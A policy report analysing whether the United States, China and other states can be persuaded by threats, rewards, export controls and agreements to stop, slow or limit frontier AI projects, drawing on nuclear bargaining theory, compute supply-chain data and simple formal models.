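# Whether state AI projects can be deterred by diplomacy rather than force

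## The question and the ideas it rests on

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Private companies do most of the work of building them, but a few governments can run that work themselves, fund or direct it, or order it to stop. A state AI project is frontier development over which a government has that kind of control, whoever employs the engineers.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and the public supported their doing so. Critics replied that each state would have an incentive to break a moratorium, even though all states might be better off under one. *Are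 we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes this objection and disputes it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

The narrower question behind that exchange is whether one government can use threats, pressure, rewards and agreements to get another to give up a frontier AI project, or never begin one, without attacking or sabotaging the project.

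A government might want to deter another state's AI project because it fears the military advantage that project could bring. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish an advantage that would let one state subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents still worked, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly" that would cancel those deterrents too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" for the fear that the leading state would go on to undermine another country's survival. A government might also fear that developers would build a system they could no longer correct or shut down, which would endanger people in countries that had no part in building it. A race makes both dangers worse, because a government that expects a rival to overtake it has reason to hurry and to skimp on safety, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum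 and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. All of this is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom that paper cites, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other writers expect AI to ease conflict by speeding up growth or by helping to monitor arms agreements.

### Threats, rewards and promises

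Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about nuclear bargaining in the 1960s. Deterrence is persuading a government not to start something by making it expect bad consequences if it does. Compellence, a word Schelling chose in *The Art of Commitment* for want of a better one, is persuading a government to stop or undo something it has begun. An inducement is a reward for restraint. An assurance is a believable promise that a state that complies will not be punished or exploited afterwards.

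A public library can use all four. The notice about late fees deters readers from keeping books too long. Once a book is overdue, the library can suspend the reader's card until the book is returned, which is compellence. A voucher for anyone who returns a book this week would be an inducement. The librarian's promise that the card will work again once the book is returned, with no further fine, is an assurance.

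Schelling distinguishes deterrence from compellence mostly by who has to act and when. A government that deters sets up its threat and then waits, if possible for ever. A government that compels usually has to start something unpleasant that it can itself bear to continue, and stop when the other side gives way. It needs a deadline, "otherwise tomorrow never comes", and it has to say how much compliance is enough. Giving way to compellence is also more humiliating than being deterred. Nobody could prove that the Western alliance had deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and Moscow could say that it had never planned one, but it could not plausibly say that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962 anyway.

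Asking a state to stop work in progress is much like compellence, even when officials call it deterrence. Schelling observed that the demand is simple if the activity is discrete, as with spy flights, where the answer to "how much?" is "none at all". A demand to stop supporting insurgents is harder, because the support is complex, ill defined and difficult to observe. AI development is more like support for insurgents. Civilian and military uses share the same machines, and each new model may be only somewhat better than the last, so a government can pass a limit in steps too small to provoke a response (Schelling's "salami tactics"). Deterrence in the strict sense is possible only against a state without a project. The United States and China already develop frontier AI, so nearly anything one asks of the other is compellence.

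This matters because compellence has a poor record. Reid Pauly's *When Do Threats Work?* (2025) gives three counts, in which US threats succeeded 18, 29 and 31 per cent of the time. Stronger states in general have achieved their compellent aims 36 per cent of the time. These figures are probably less informative about deterrence, because the states easiest to deter never start a programme and so never appear as cases.

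Pauly attributes the failures to governments attending to their threats and neglecting their assurances. Steps that make a state's threat more believable tend to make its promise to spare a target that complies less believable, and a target that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. It is especially severe for diplomatic pressure. *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (Pauly 2025) notes that a state can spare its target a military strike by doing nothing, whereas sanctions usually start before the target complies, so somebody has to act to lift them. His example of the 2019 US talks with North Korea also shows how assurances differ from inducements. Lifting sanctions after disarmament would have kept an assurance, while the additional aid and investment on offer were inducements.

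### Where diplomacy ends and force begins

The diplomatic instruments are persuasion, sanctions, export controls, pressure from allies, rewards and negotiated agreements. Persuasion includes giving the other side information it wants. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their internal systems can do, partly so that each can judge how close the other is to something dangerous. Sanctions restrict a state's trade or finance broadly, while export controls forbid the sale of particular goods, such as advanced chips. An ally can threaten to withdraw its protection or supplies. Agreements often combine several instruments. In the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) present in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition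 led by the United States and China would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure to encourage them to join, and could impose economic sanctions on those reluctant to do so.

Such pressure can achieve a lot when one state depends on another, meaning that it would lose a great deal in trade, technology or protection if the other cut it off. Schelling gives an example from June 1945. French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and their commanders announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army could not do without those supplies, and it withdrew.

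This report counts armed attack and sabotage as force. Schelling draws the line differently in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. He treats exploiting the power to hurt as diplomacy, though a vicious kind, because it works by influencing the other side's choices. He contrasts this with using brute force to take something without needing anyone's consent. The distinction is useful, but it would make bombing a data centre "diplomacy" whenever the bomber hoped to influence the other side's future choices. Because this report asks whether state AI projects can be deterred without attack, it has to define force by the means used.

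Export controls and cyberattacks are hard to classify as diplomacy or force. An export control can work without changing anybody's mind, since a government that cannot buy chips will train smaller systems whether or not it wants to. By Schelling's test, that looks rather like brute force. Export controls still belong with diplomacy, because the state imposing them only withholds goods within its own reach, breaks nothing, and can offer to resume sales. A cyberattack on a data centre is sabotage, and therefore force, because it enters another state's machines and damages them, even if it leaves no rubble or stays secret. The best-known deterrence proposal for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by Hendrycks and colleagues, also counts as force because it relies on rivals threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

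### Four outcomes

Writers who say that pressure "deterred" a government may mean any of four results, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

*Never starting* is deterrence in the strict sense, and it is the hardest result to demonstrate. Schelling noted that if the threat was in place early enough, the target may never have been tempted to start, and so may never have decided to refrain.

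*Stopping* means that the work ends and does not resume under another name. It is easier to see, so it hurts the government's pride more.

*Slowing* means that the project continues, but later or on a smaller scale. In Pauly's account, Iran came close to this in 2003, when the government, under military threat, scaled back its weapons work and moved part of it underground and into activities it could more easily deny. The value of slowing depends on what others do with the time. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn likewise argue that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up but cannot keep a technology contained.

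*Accepting limits* means the project continues openly but does not exceed an agreed maximum, as with Iran's nuclear programme under the 2015 deal. Scher and colleagues call their proposal a halt, but it belongs here at least as much as under stopping, because it allows small training runs and the continued use of existing AI.

### Training runs and nuclear programmes

A current AI model is a mathematical function with hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The model's behaviour depends on these weights, which are set by a process called a training run rather than written line by line by programmers. Computers feed the model examples, measure how far its output is from what the developers want, adjust the weights to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

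Training the largest AI models requires many chips because it takes so much arithmetic. Engineers count this arithmetic in FLOP, single operations on numbers, and according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 8,000 years for such a run, and 30,000 chips would need about three months. Those 30,000 chips would draw around 20 megawatts before any cooling, as much as a small town. Because the largest runs need so much hardware and power, companies have announced data-centre investments that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts at hundreds of billions of dollars. The treaty proposed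 by Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 2025 maximum, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training a model takes skilled people as well as this computing power, which is generally called compute. They design the training run, prepare the data, fix what breaks and find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same number of operations. AI coding agents now do a significant share of that engineering. Once training is over, anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file, but running the model still takes chips.

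A nuclear weapons programme has a physical bottleneck, the fissile material that sustains an explosive chain reaction. The two main ways to obtain it are uranium enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment, usually done in fast-spinning centrifuges, raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and around 90 per cent for weapons. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both technologies are dual-use, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also help a state build a bomb.

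The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is built around this fact. It recognises five nuclear-armed states, and the other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna carries out the inspections. Its staff use visits, seals, cameras and samples to check what a government has declared. Its board can report a state to the United Nations Security Council, but the agency has no means of its own to punish anyone.

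### The nuclear comparison and its critics

AI is usually compared with nuclear technology because both are dual-use and pose dangers well beyond the country that develops them. Governments also have a long record of trying to dissuade one another from pursuing nuclear programmes, including at least 21 occasions, by Pauly's count, when they threatened sanctions or force to uphold non-proliferation.

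Many people think the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is misleading. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that even the writers who draw these lessons stress the differences. AI is software and hard to monitor, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and nothing has produced a shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI development is spread across tens of firms and countries. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a state either has the bomb or does not, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees, although they allow that superintelligence might change this. They also argue that AI has no ingredient as controllable as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly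 moved advanced ones into China on a large scale, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own.

The two camps may disagree less about chips than they seem to. Scher and colleagues need chips only to be expensive, specialised and necessary by the thousand, as they are for frontier training, not as scarce as plutonium. Hatz defends the nuclear analogy more generally, arguing that many uses of it never required a close likeness. Nuclear history supplies concepts for describing a bargain and warnings about bargains that failed, and neither depends on AI behaving like uranium. That seems right for how governments respond to threats and promises, but much less so for inspection, where what an inspector can find depends on the technology's physical properties.

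The harder objection to deterring AI projects is that AI has so many uses. A country can renounce nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but renouncing frontier AI may mean giving up something useful to its whole economy as well as its armed forces. The same threat or reward would then have to outweigh a larger loss, so success rates from the nuclear record probably overstate the chances of deterring AI projects.

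## Which states can run a frontier AI project, and what they depend on

At the end of 2026, only the United States and China have a position at the AI frontier that they could give up. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses customs records to track chips. It estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China, and the remaining 18 per cent in all other countries combined. The American share is growing, and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's figures (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

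China's share of the world's AI computing capacity depends on the unit of measurement. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips, but many are weaker models, so they supply only about a tenth of the computing performance. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses electrical power and puts China's share at 11 per cent. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

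The leading models come from the United States and China. Poleg, a commentator who charts Epoch AI's database, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, every model to hold the top score since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

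Estimates of the gap in late 2026 disagree, partly because they measure different things. Wang says six to nine months. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot took 93 days to match one American model, but still trailed the best closed models by 11 or 12 points on a separate index. In April, Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that when British and American government testers tried Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on hacking tasks in July, it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top US models. Models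 with similar average scores can still differ a lot on hard tasks, and hacking is one of the tasks that worry rival governments most. Three to nine months seems a fair estimate for released models, but outsiders cannot compare unreleased ones.

### States that have some of the pieces

The United Kingdom, France, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Japan, India and Russia each have part of what a frontier project needs. Getting enough chips for a single training run may not be the main obstacle. Stanford HAI (2026) estimates the world's stock at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. One per cent of that would be 171,000, about enough to match the largest known training run of 2025 in three months. But the chips in a country with that many usually belong to several companies, which use them for other things. A frontier developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving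 customers, a large team of specialised researchers, and enough money to repeat all this on a larger scale, because the world's stock of compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year.

A government may also lack control over what happens on its territory. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the activities of companies headquartered in a country from the activities that take place there. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov note that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its activities is enough to show that the government has control.

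The United Kingdom hosts frontier research at Google DeepMind in London, but DeepMind's owner is the American company Alphabet, which could move the work to California. The British government does have unusual expertise of its own. Its AI Security Institute was one of the two bodies that ran the July test, reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). France has a domestically headquartered developer, Mistral, and plenty of nuclear power, but it buys its AI chips from American companies.

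The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and land, but they recruit many of their researchers abroad and need the US government's permission to import the best chips. They are also exposed to war in their region. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

South Korea makes memory that nearly every AI chip needs, and Japan makes machines and chemicals for chip factories. Both have capable engineers and some language models of their own, but no frontier developer, and both rely on the United States for defence. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that Japan, Germany and France, once leaders in supercomputing, had only a marginal share of AI computing clusters. India has a very large number of software engineers, many of whom work for foreign companies, but little compute. Russia has gas, good mathematicians and several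 language models, but Western export restrictions have pushed it towards smugglers and Chinese suppliers.

Any of these governments can get close to the frontier without training a model, because some developers publish their models' weights. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. A state that agreed never to start a frontier project could therefore still run and adapt a fairly recent model, which makes the promise easier to give but less valuable to other states.

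### Who could withhold what

*Chip design* is mostly American. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, so the US government can deny good chips to almost anyone. China's alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The programming tools for Chinese chips are also unstable and badly documented, while Nvidia's are mature, so Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

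*Chip manufacture* depends on one company, Taiwan's TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, including those American companies design. Taiwan could in principle cut off the United States, but it relies on American support against China and is very unlikely to try. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, though Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* (2026) points out that the new American factories still depend on suppliers around the world. China could stop Taiwan's exports only by force, and would suffer badly itself. In Epoch's model of a Taiwan crisis and of economic decoupling, China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

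*Lithography machines* print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. The Dutch government licenses their export, and the US government also has influence over it because the machines contain American technology. China cannot buy the most advanced type, and its shortage of good equipment makes it expensive to produce AI chips on the scale that frontier work needs.

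*Memory* is a weakness for China. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and the main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. South Korea could withhold memory from either China or the United States. But SK Hynix also has factories in China, and in October 2026 it was negotiating for licences to equip them, so both Washington and Beijing can pressure the company.

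*Electricity* is harder for a foreign government to withhold, because the United States and China can each generate their own. JPMorganChase counts China's "vast energy infrastructure" among its strengths. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that limited grid capacity, permits and local opposition are slowing data centre development in the United States.

China has some leverage over the United States through its *researchers*. Wang notes that American laboratories employ many Chinese researchers, who come for the pay, the colleagues and the greater supply of compute. Beijing could discourage them from leaving. Washington could also refuse them visas, but that would hurt American laboratories. Fewer may now be moving, since the AI Index found that migration of AI talent to the United States had dropped by 89 per cent.

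Money separates the United States from everyone else. Carnegie expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 per cent of US GDP. The AI Index put private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude public money, which is more important in China. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports a Chinese plan to invest $532 billion in computing over five years. Even if fully spent, this would be about $106 billion a year, less than a sixth of what the American companies are expected to spend in 2026. Chinese companies cannot easily close the gap from sales, because the six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

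Raw materials are the main thing China can withhold. It has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. Rare earths are a group of metals also used in magnets and precision machinery. More than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers receive comes from China. That share is small, but it is a poor guide to the damage because a factory can stop if it lacks a single chemical. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the usual focus on chips and models makes the United States look stronger than it is, and starts its analysis with raw materials and energy. How much a rare-earth embargo would slow American AI depends on stockpiles and on how quickly other countries could refine the metals. An embargo would also affect factories in Taiwan and South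 Korea, and so might anger governments that China has reason to keep neutral.

| State | Chips | Power | Researchers and money | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Designs the best; relies on Taiwan to make them and on South Korea for much of the memory | Slow grid connections and permits | Plenty of both; many researchers come from abroad | China, for rare earths; Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands in theory |
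| China | Makes weaker ones; imports, rents or smuggles better ones | Plentiful | Many researchers; much less private money | United States, with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan |
| United Kingdom | Imports | Expensive | Strong researchers, many in American companies | United States |
| France | Imports | Plentiful nuclear power | Strong researchers; modest money | United States |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Import with US permission | Plentiful | Money, but few researchers of their own | United States |
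| South Korea | Makes memory; imports AI processors | Imports fuel | Good engineers; moderate money | United States |
| Japan | Makes materials and equipment; imports AI processors | Imports fuel | Good engineers; moderate money | United States |
| India | Imports | Unreliable in places | Many engineers; little money for AI | United States |
| Russia | Smuggles, or buys from China | Plentiful | Good mathematicians; little money | China |

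### Governments and the companies that do the work

Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They use some of it and rent some to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A foreign government that wants an American project to stop would naturally approach the US government, which neither owns the project nor pays for most of it.

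Washington can put pressure on an AI company because it controls exports and is a large customer. It is less clear whether it can order a halt. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies put defence orders first, and in 2023 the Biden administration used it to require reports on the largest training runs. Using the law to stop training would stretch it much further, and the company could challenge the order in court. A lasting halt would probably need an act of Congress. The companies might resist less than expected, since Parrack notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all called for a slower pace.

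A foreign government would also have to consider how long an American promise would last. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by Rhodium Group in December 2026, describes the US government as still choosing between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly. Rhodium considers a middle course more likely. Beijing might reasonably hesitate to make permanent concessions in return for chips that the next administration could withhold again.

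Beijing has more control over its companies, although most of its leading developers are private too. In 2020 its regulators halted the stock-market launch of Ant Group, a finance company with close ties to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), citing Reuters, says that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 is at least as powerful as an H100, and Epoch's estimates of smuggling imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Beijing was therefore keeping its companies from chips equivalent to around 30 per cent of that total. It probably wanted to protect Huawei and reduce dependence on America, not to slow AI down, but the episode suggests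 that it can make its developers accept a large loss. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also cites Beijing's policy as one reason why Chinese developers compete on things other than raw capability.

If both governments signed an agreement to halt, Beijing could probably carry it out faster, and Washington would have more trouble with courts, Congress and the next election. China would have difficulty persuading others that it had really stopped. Beijing's control also gives it the option of pooling its companies' compute, a possibility Parrack considers, while Washington may be unable to do the same. The leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. Pooling would shrink or remove that advantage, even though the United States as a whole would still have far more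 chips.

Bargaining with the other states is complicated in a different way, because a deal with them may not stop a project unless Washington agrees too. The British government could agree to stop frontier work in London, but Alphabet could carry on elsewhere. A Gulf government could switch off an American company's data centre without ending the American project that used it.

### Does it help that so few states are capable?

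Diplomacy may be easier with two capable states than with twenty. A single agreement between them would cover 82 per cent of the compute in Epoch's count, each would have one main rival to watch, and together they could keep chips from anyone who tried to take their place. This concentration may well last. Europe 2031 forecasts that China will have around 15 per cent of the world's compute in 2031, Europe 5 per cent and other countries outside the United States 11 per cent, which leaves the United States about 69 per cent.

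The states easiest to pressure are behind the frontier. The United States could probably stop an Emirati project by refusing to license chip exports, but the most advanced work would continue in California. No state has comparable leverage over the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands supply things it cannot quickly replace, but all three rely on American protection.

China is more vulnerable than its status as one of "two superpowers" suggests. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company does not expect to close, however, and the chips waiting in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing will accept delays to become less dependent. With only two main parties,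 either can also prevent an agreement by refusing to join, whereas a treaty among twenty could survive the loss of one or two.

The number of states an agreement would need to cover also depends on where it sets its limit. Only two states can reach the frontier, but Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far below the frontier. About 300 H100s could complete a training run of that size in three months. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, so 300 would cost roughly ten million dollars. Nearly any government could afford that, as could many companies and some universities.

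## How a government weighs stopping against continuing

A government under pressure to end its frontier AI project has to compare what it expects from carrying on with what it expects from giving way. Continuing is worth

p·V − k − q·S

where V is the value of success, p is the chance of success and k is the cost of the project. S is the size of the punishment that other states threaten, and q is the chance that they impose it. Stopping is worth

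r·R − d·L

where R is the promised reward and r is the chance that the other side honours the promise. The last term covers the danger of stopping alone. A rival may go on regardless, with chance d, and L is the extra loss to a state that has stopped when that happens. It is only the *extra* loss, because a rival's success would also hurt a state that had kept going. The government stops if stopping is worth more than continuing.

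Different diplomatic tools change different terms in this comparison. Export controls lower p or raise k by making chips scarce. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a book chapter on the influence states get from nuclear programmes that stop short of a bomb, calls this kind of pressure deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment works through q and S, and because the two are multiplied, even an unlikely punishment can deter if it is severe enough. Inducements raise R, but a large R has little effect if r is low. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argued that sanctions will remain useful against nuclear programmes only if states that hold back actually receive the benefits. It wanted Congress and the executive to consult more closely so that later sanctions would not break a deal already in force.

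### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and do not measure any real state. One column describes a state that depends on others for its chips, and the other a great power with a serious rival.

| Term | Meaning | Dependent state | Great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Value of success | 100 | 100 |
| p | Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| k | Cost of the project | 10 | 10 |
| S | Size of the punishment | 40 | 40 |
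| q | Chance of the punishment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | Promised reward | 30 | 30 |
| r | Chance of getting the reward | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| L | Extra loss from stopping alone | 60 | 100 |
| d | Chance that the rival goes on | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| | **Value of continuing** | 20 | 20 |
| | **Value of stopping** | 18 | −26 |

The dependent state narrowly prefers to continue. If someone convinces it that the chance of a rival continuing is 5 per cent rather than 10, stopping becomes worth 21 and it stops, even though the punishment and the reward are unchanged.

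The great power is much harder to persuade to stop. Other states would have to raise the punishment from 40 to more than 132, which is more than success is worth. Making the original punishment certain would not be enough, because continuing would then be worth 0, while stopping is worth −26. A reward alone would have to be nearly 88. But if d fell below 0.04, the original punishment and reward would be enough.

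Between rivals, then, confidence that the other side will stop matters more than penalties. In this example, cutting d by ten percentage points does as much as adding 20 to the punishment. That confidence is hard to get, because a d of 0.04 means being 96 per cent sure of what a rival is doing in secret. Penalties can help indirectly, because a government that expects its rival to suffer for cheating has more reason to believe the rival will stop.

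The formula also keeps V the same whatever the rival does, which may be wrong because being the only state with a technology could be worth more than being one of two. Suppose V rises to 130 if the rival is certain to stop. Continuing is then worth 35 and stopping only 24, even with d at zero, so the government would prefer to continue while its rival stops. A penalty would still be necessary, although 62 would now be about enough. More confidence by itself makes a deal possible only if both governments prefer joint restraint to winning, and outsiders do not know whether Washington and Beijing do.

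Another assumption is that a state escapes punishment by stopping. Pauly's assurance dilemma arises when the state doubts this. If the dependent state, with d at 0.05, thinks there is a one-in-five chance it will suffer the same punishment after stopping, the value of stopping falls from 21 to 13. If it thinks the chance is one in two, the same as if it continues, the threat has no effect.

### When a nuclear deal is possible

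So far the chances of punishment and reward have been fixed, but in practice they depend on what the other government will find worth doing when the time comes. The political scientists Bas and Coe analyse this dependence for nuclear programmes in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018).

Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, details an earlier version, written with Bas. In each period, one state, the builder, can work on a bomb. It must master two stages, and luck affects how long each takes. Its opponent can make concessions or attack, but has imperfect intelligence about whether the builder is working and how far it has got. Their related paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), describes what happens without a deal. The opponent watches and waits until the bomb seems imminent, then attacks. Sometimes it waits too long, and sometimes it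 attacks a programme that was not close. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) explains that the 2016 model rules out deals because a builder could promise to stop and then work in secret. The 2018 article examines when a deal could still hold.

A deal is possible only if the two sides would otherwise end up in a costly conflict. The builder must get more from the deal than it would without one, or it will cheat. The opponent must get at least as much as it would without a deal, or it will not offer one. Both conditions can hold only if going without a deal would destroy something the two could share. In the 2012 version, only war destroys anything, so without a prospect of war there is nothing to share. The opponent may therefore prefer a generous deal to war and still not offer one, because it would do even better by conceding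 less and letting the builder get the bomb.

Spaniel (2019), in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, is more optimistic. He argues that a state's opponents have reason to offer it concessions even when it could afford a bomb and would not face an attack. The disagreement depends partly on what a programme costs. If the builder saves a lot of money by stopping, the two sides can share the savings even when nobody is threatening war.

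Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely early or late in a nuclear weapons programme. A deal holds only if the expected punishment for cheating outweighs the temptation to cheat. A state far from a bomb has little to gain from cheating, so the threat of sanctions can be enough to deter it. A state close to a bomb has much more to gain, but it knows its opponent would attack at once if it discovered the cheating. In the middle, the state is too close to a bomb for sanctions to deter it, but not close enough for the threat of an immediate attack to be believable.

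The 2012 version gives an exact condition for a late deal, provided that the opponent really would go to war without one:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·c ≥ λ·g

In the inequality, λ is the chance that a cheating builder gets the bomb in a given period, and τ is the chance that the opponent notices the cheating. The combined cost of war to the two sides is c, and g is how far the bomb would shift the balance of power. The left side is the largest penalty a cheating builder can expect, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. For illustration, let c be 0.10 and g 0.20, as shares of what is at stake, with λ at 0.3 and τ at 0.5. The penalty is 0.065 and the temptation 0.060, so the deal holds. If the programme speeds up and λ rises to 0.4, the penalty is 0.070 and the temptation 0.080, so the deal fails. Raising τ to 0.7 increases the penalty to 0.082, and the deal holds again. A faster programme may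 therefore need better monitoring for the same deal to hold.

A deal made late in a project has to be more generous because the builder is giving up more. The rival may also be more willing to offer such a deal by then. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a weak state with only a few nuclear weapons can undercut a much stronger rival's conventional forces, and that the rival may prefer to make concessions if the builder credibly promises to give up the bomb.

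The prospect of a generous late deal can also undermine an early one. Suppose the two sides agree early, on the understanding that the opponent will eventually attack if the builder cheats. The builder cheats and makes progress. By the time an attack is due, both sides would be better off with a more generous deal, so the opponent offers one. A builder that foresees this has no reason to keep the early agreement, or even to accept it. Some states might start a programme mainly to bargain it away. In the 2012 version, the opponent's best reason to carry out its threat anyway is that other potential builders are watching.

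Bas and Coe tested these predictions against the historical record of deals over nuclear programmes and found support for them. This evidence for the model cannot be very strong, because few states have ever had a nuclear weapons programme. The 2012 version warns that luck affects when programmes advance and when other states find out, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of anything else. It also criticises the common practice of counting each year of each country's history as a separate case, since what happens in one year depends on the years before. A better test would use the dates when each programme mastered each stage and when its opponents learned of it, but governments have strong reasons to hide those dates.

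### What changes when the project is AI

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to start a war over the other's data centres. If war were the only thing an agreement could prevent, Bas and Coe's model would imply that the two have nothing to share and will not reach a deal. But an AI race could destroy value in other ways, because it is expensive and may produce a system that nobody can control. Governments could divide the benefit of avoiding that danger, much as states in the model divide the savings from avoiding war, but only if both believed the danger was large. A government that thinks its engineers can control whatever they build will see much less to gain.

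AI also has civilian value that does not depend on reaching the frontier. Suppose this value is 30 for the dependent state. If complying means giving all of it up, continuing is worth 50 instead of 20. Even with d at 0.05, the punishment would have to rise from 40 to more than 98 to make the state stop. An agreement that limits new training but leaves existing systems in use avoids most of this problem, because the state keeps the 30 either way. This is a strong reason to ask governments to accept limits rather than give up AI.

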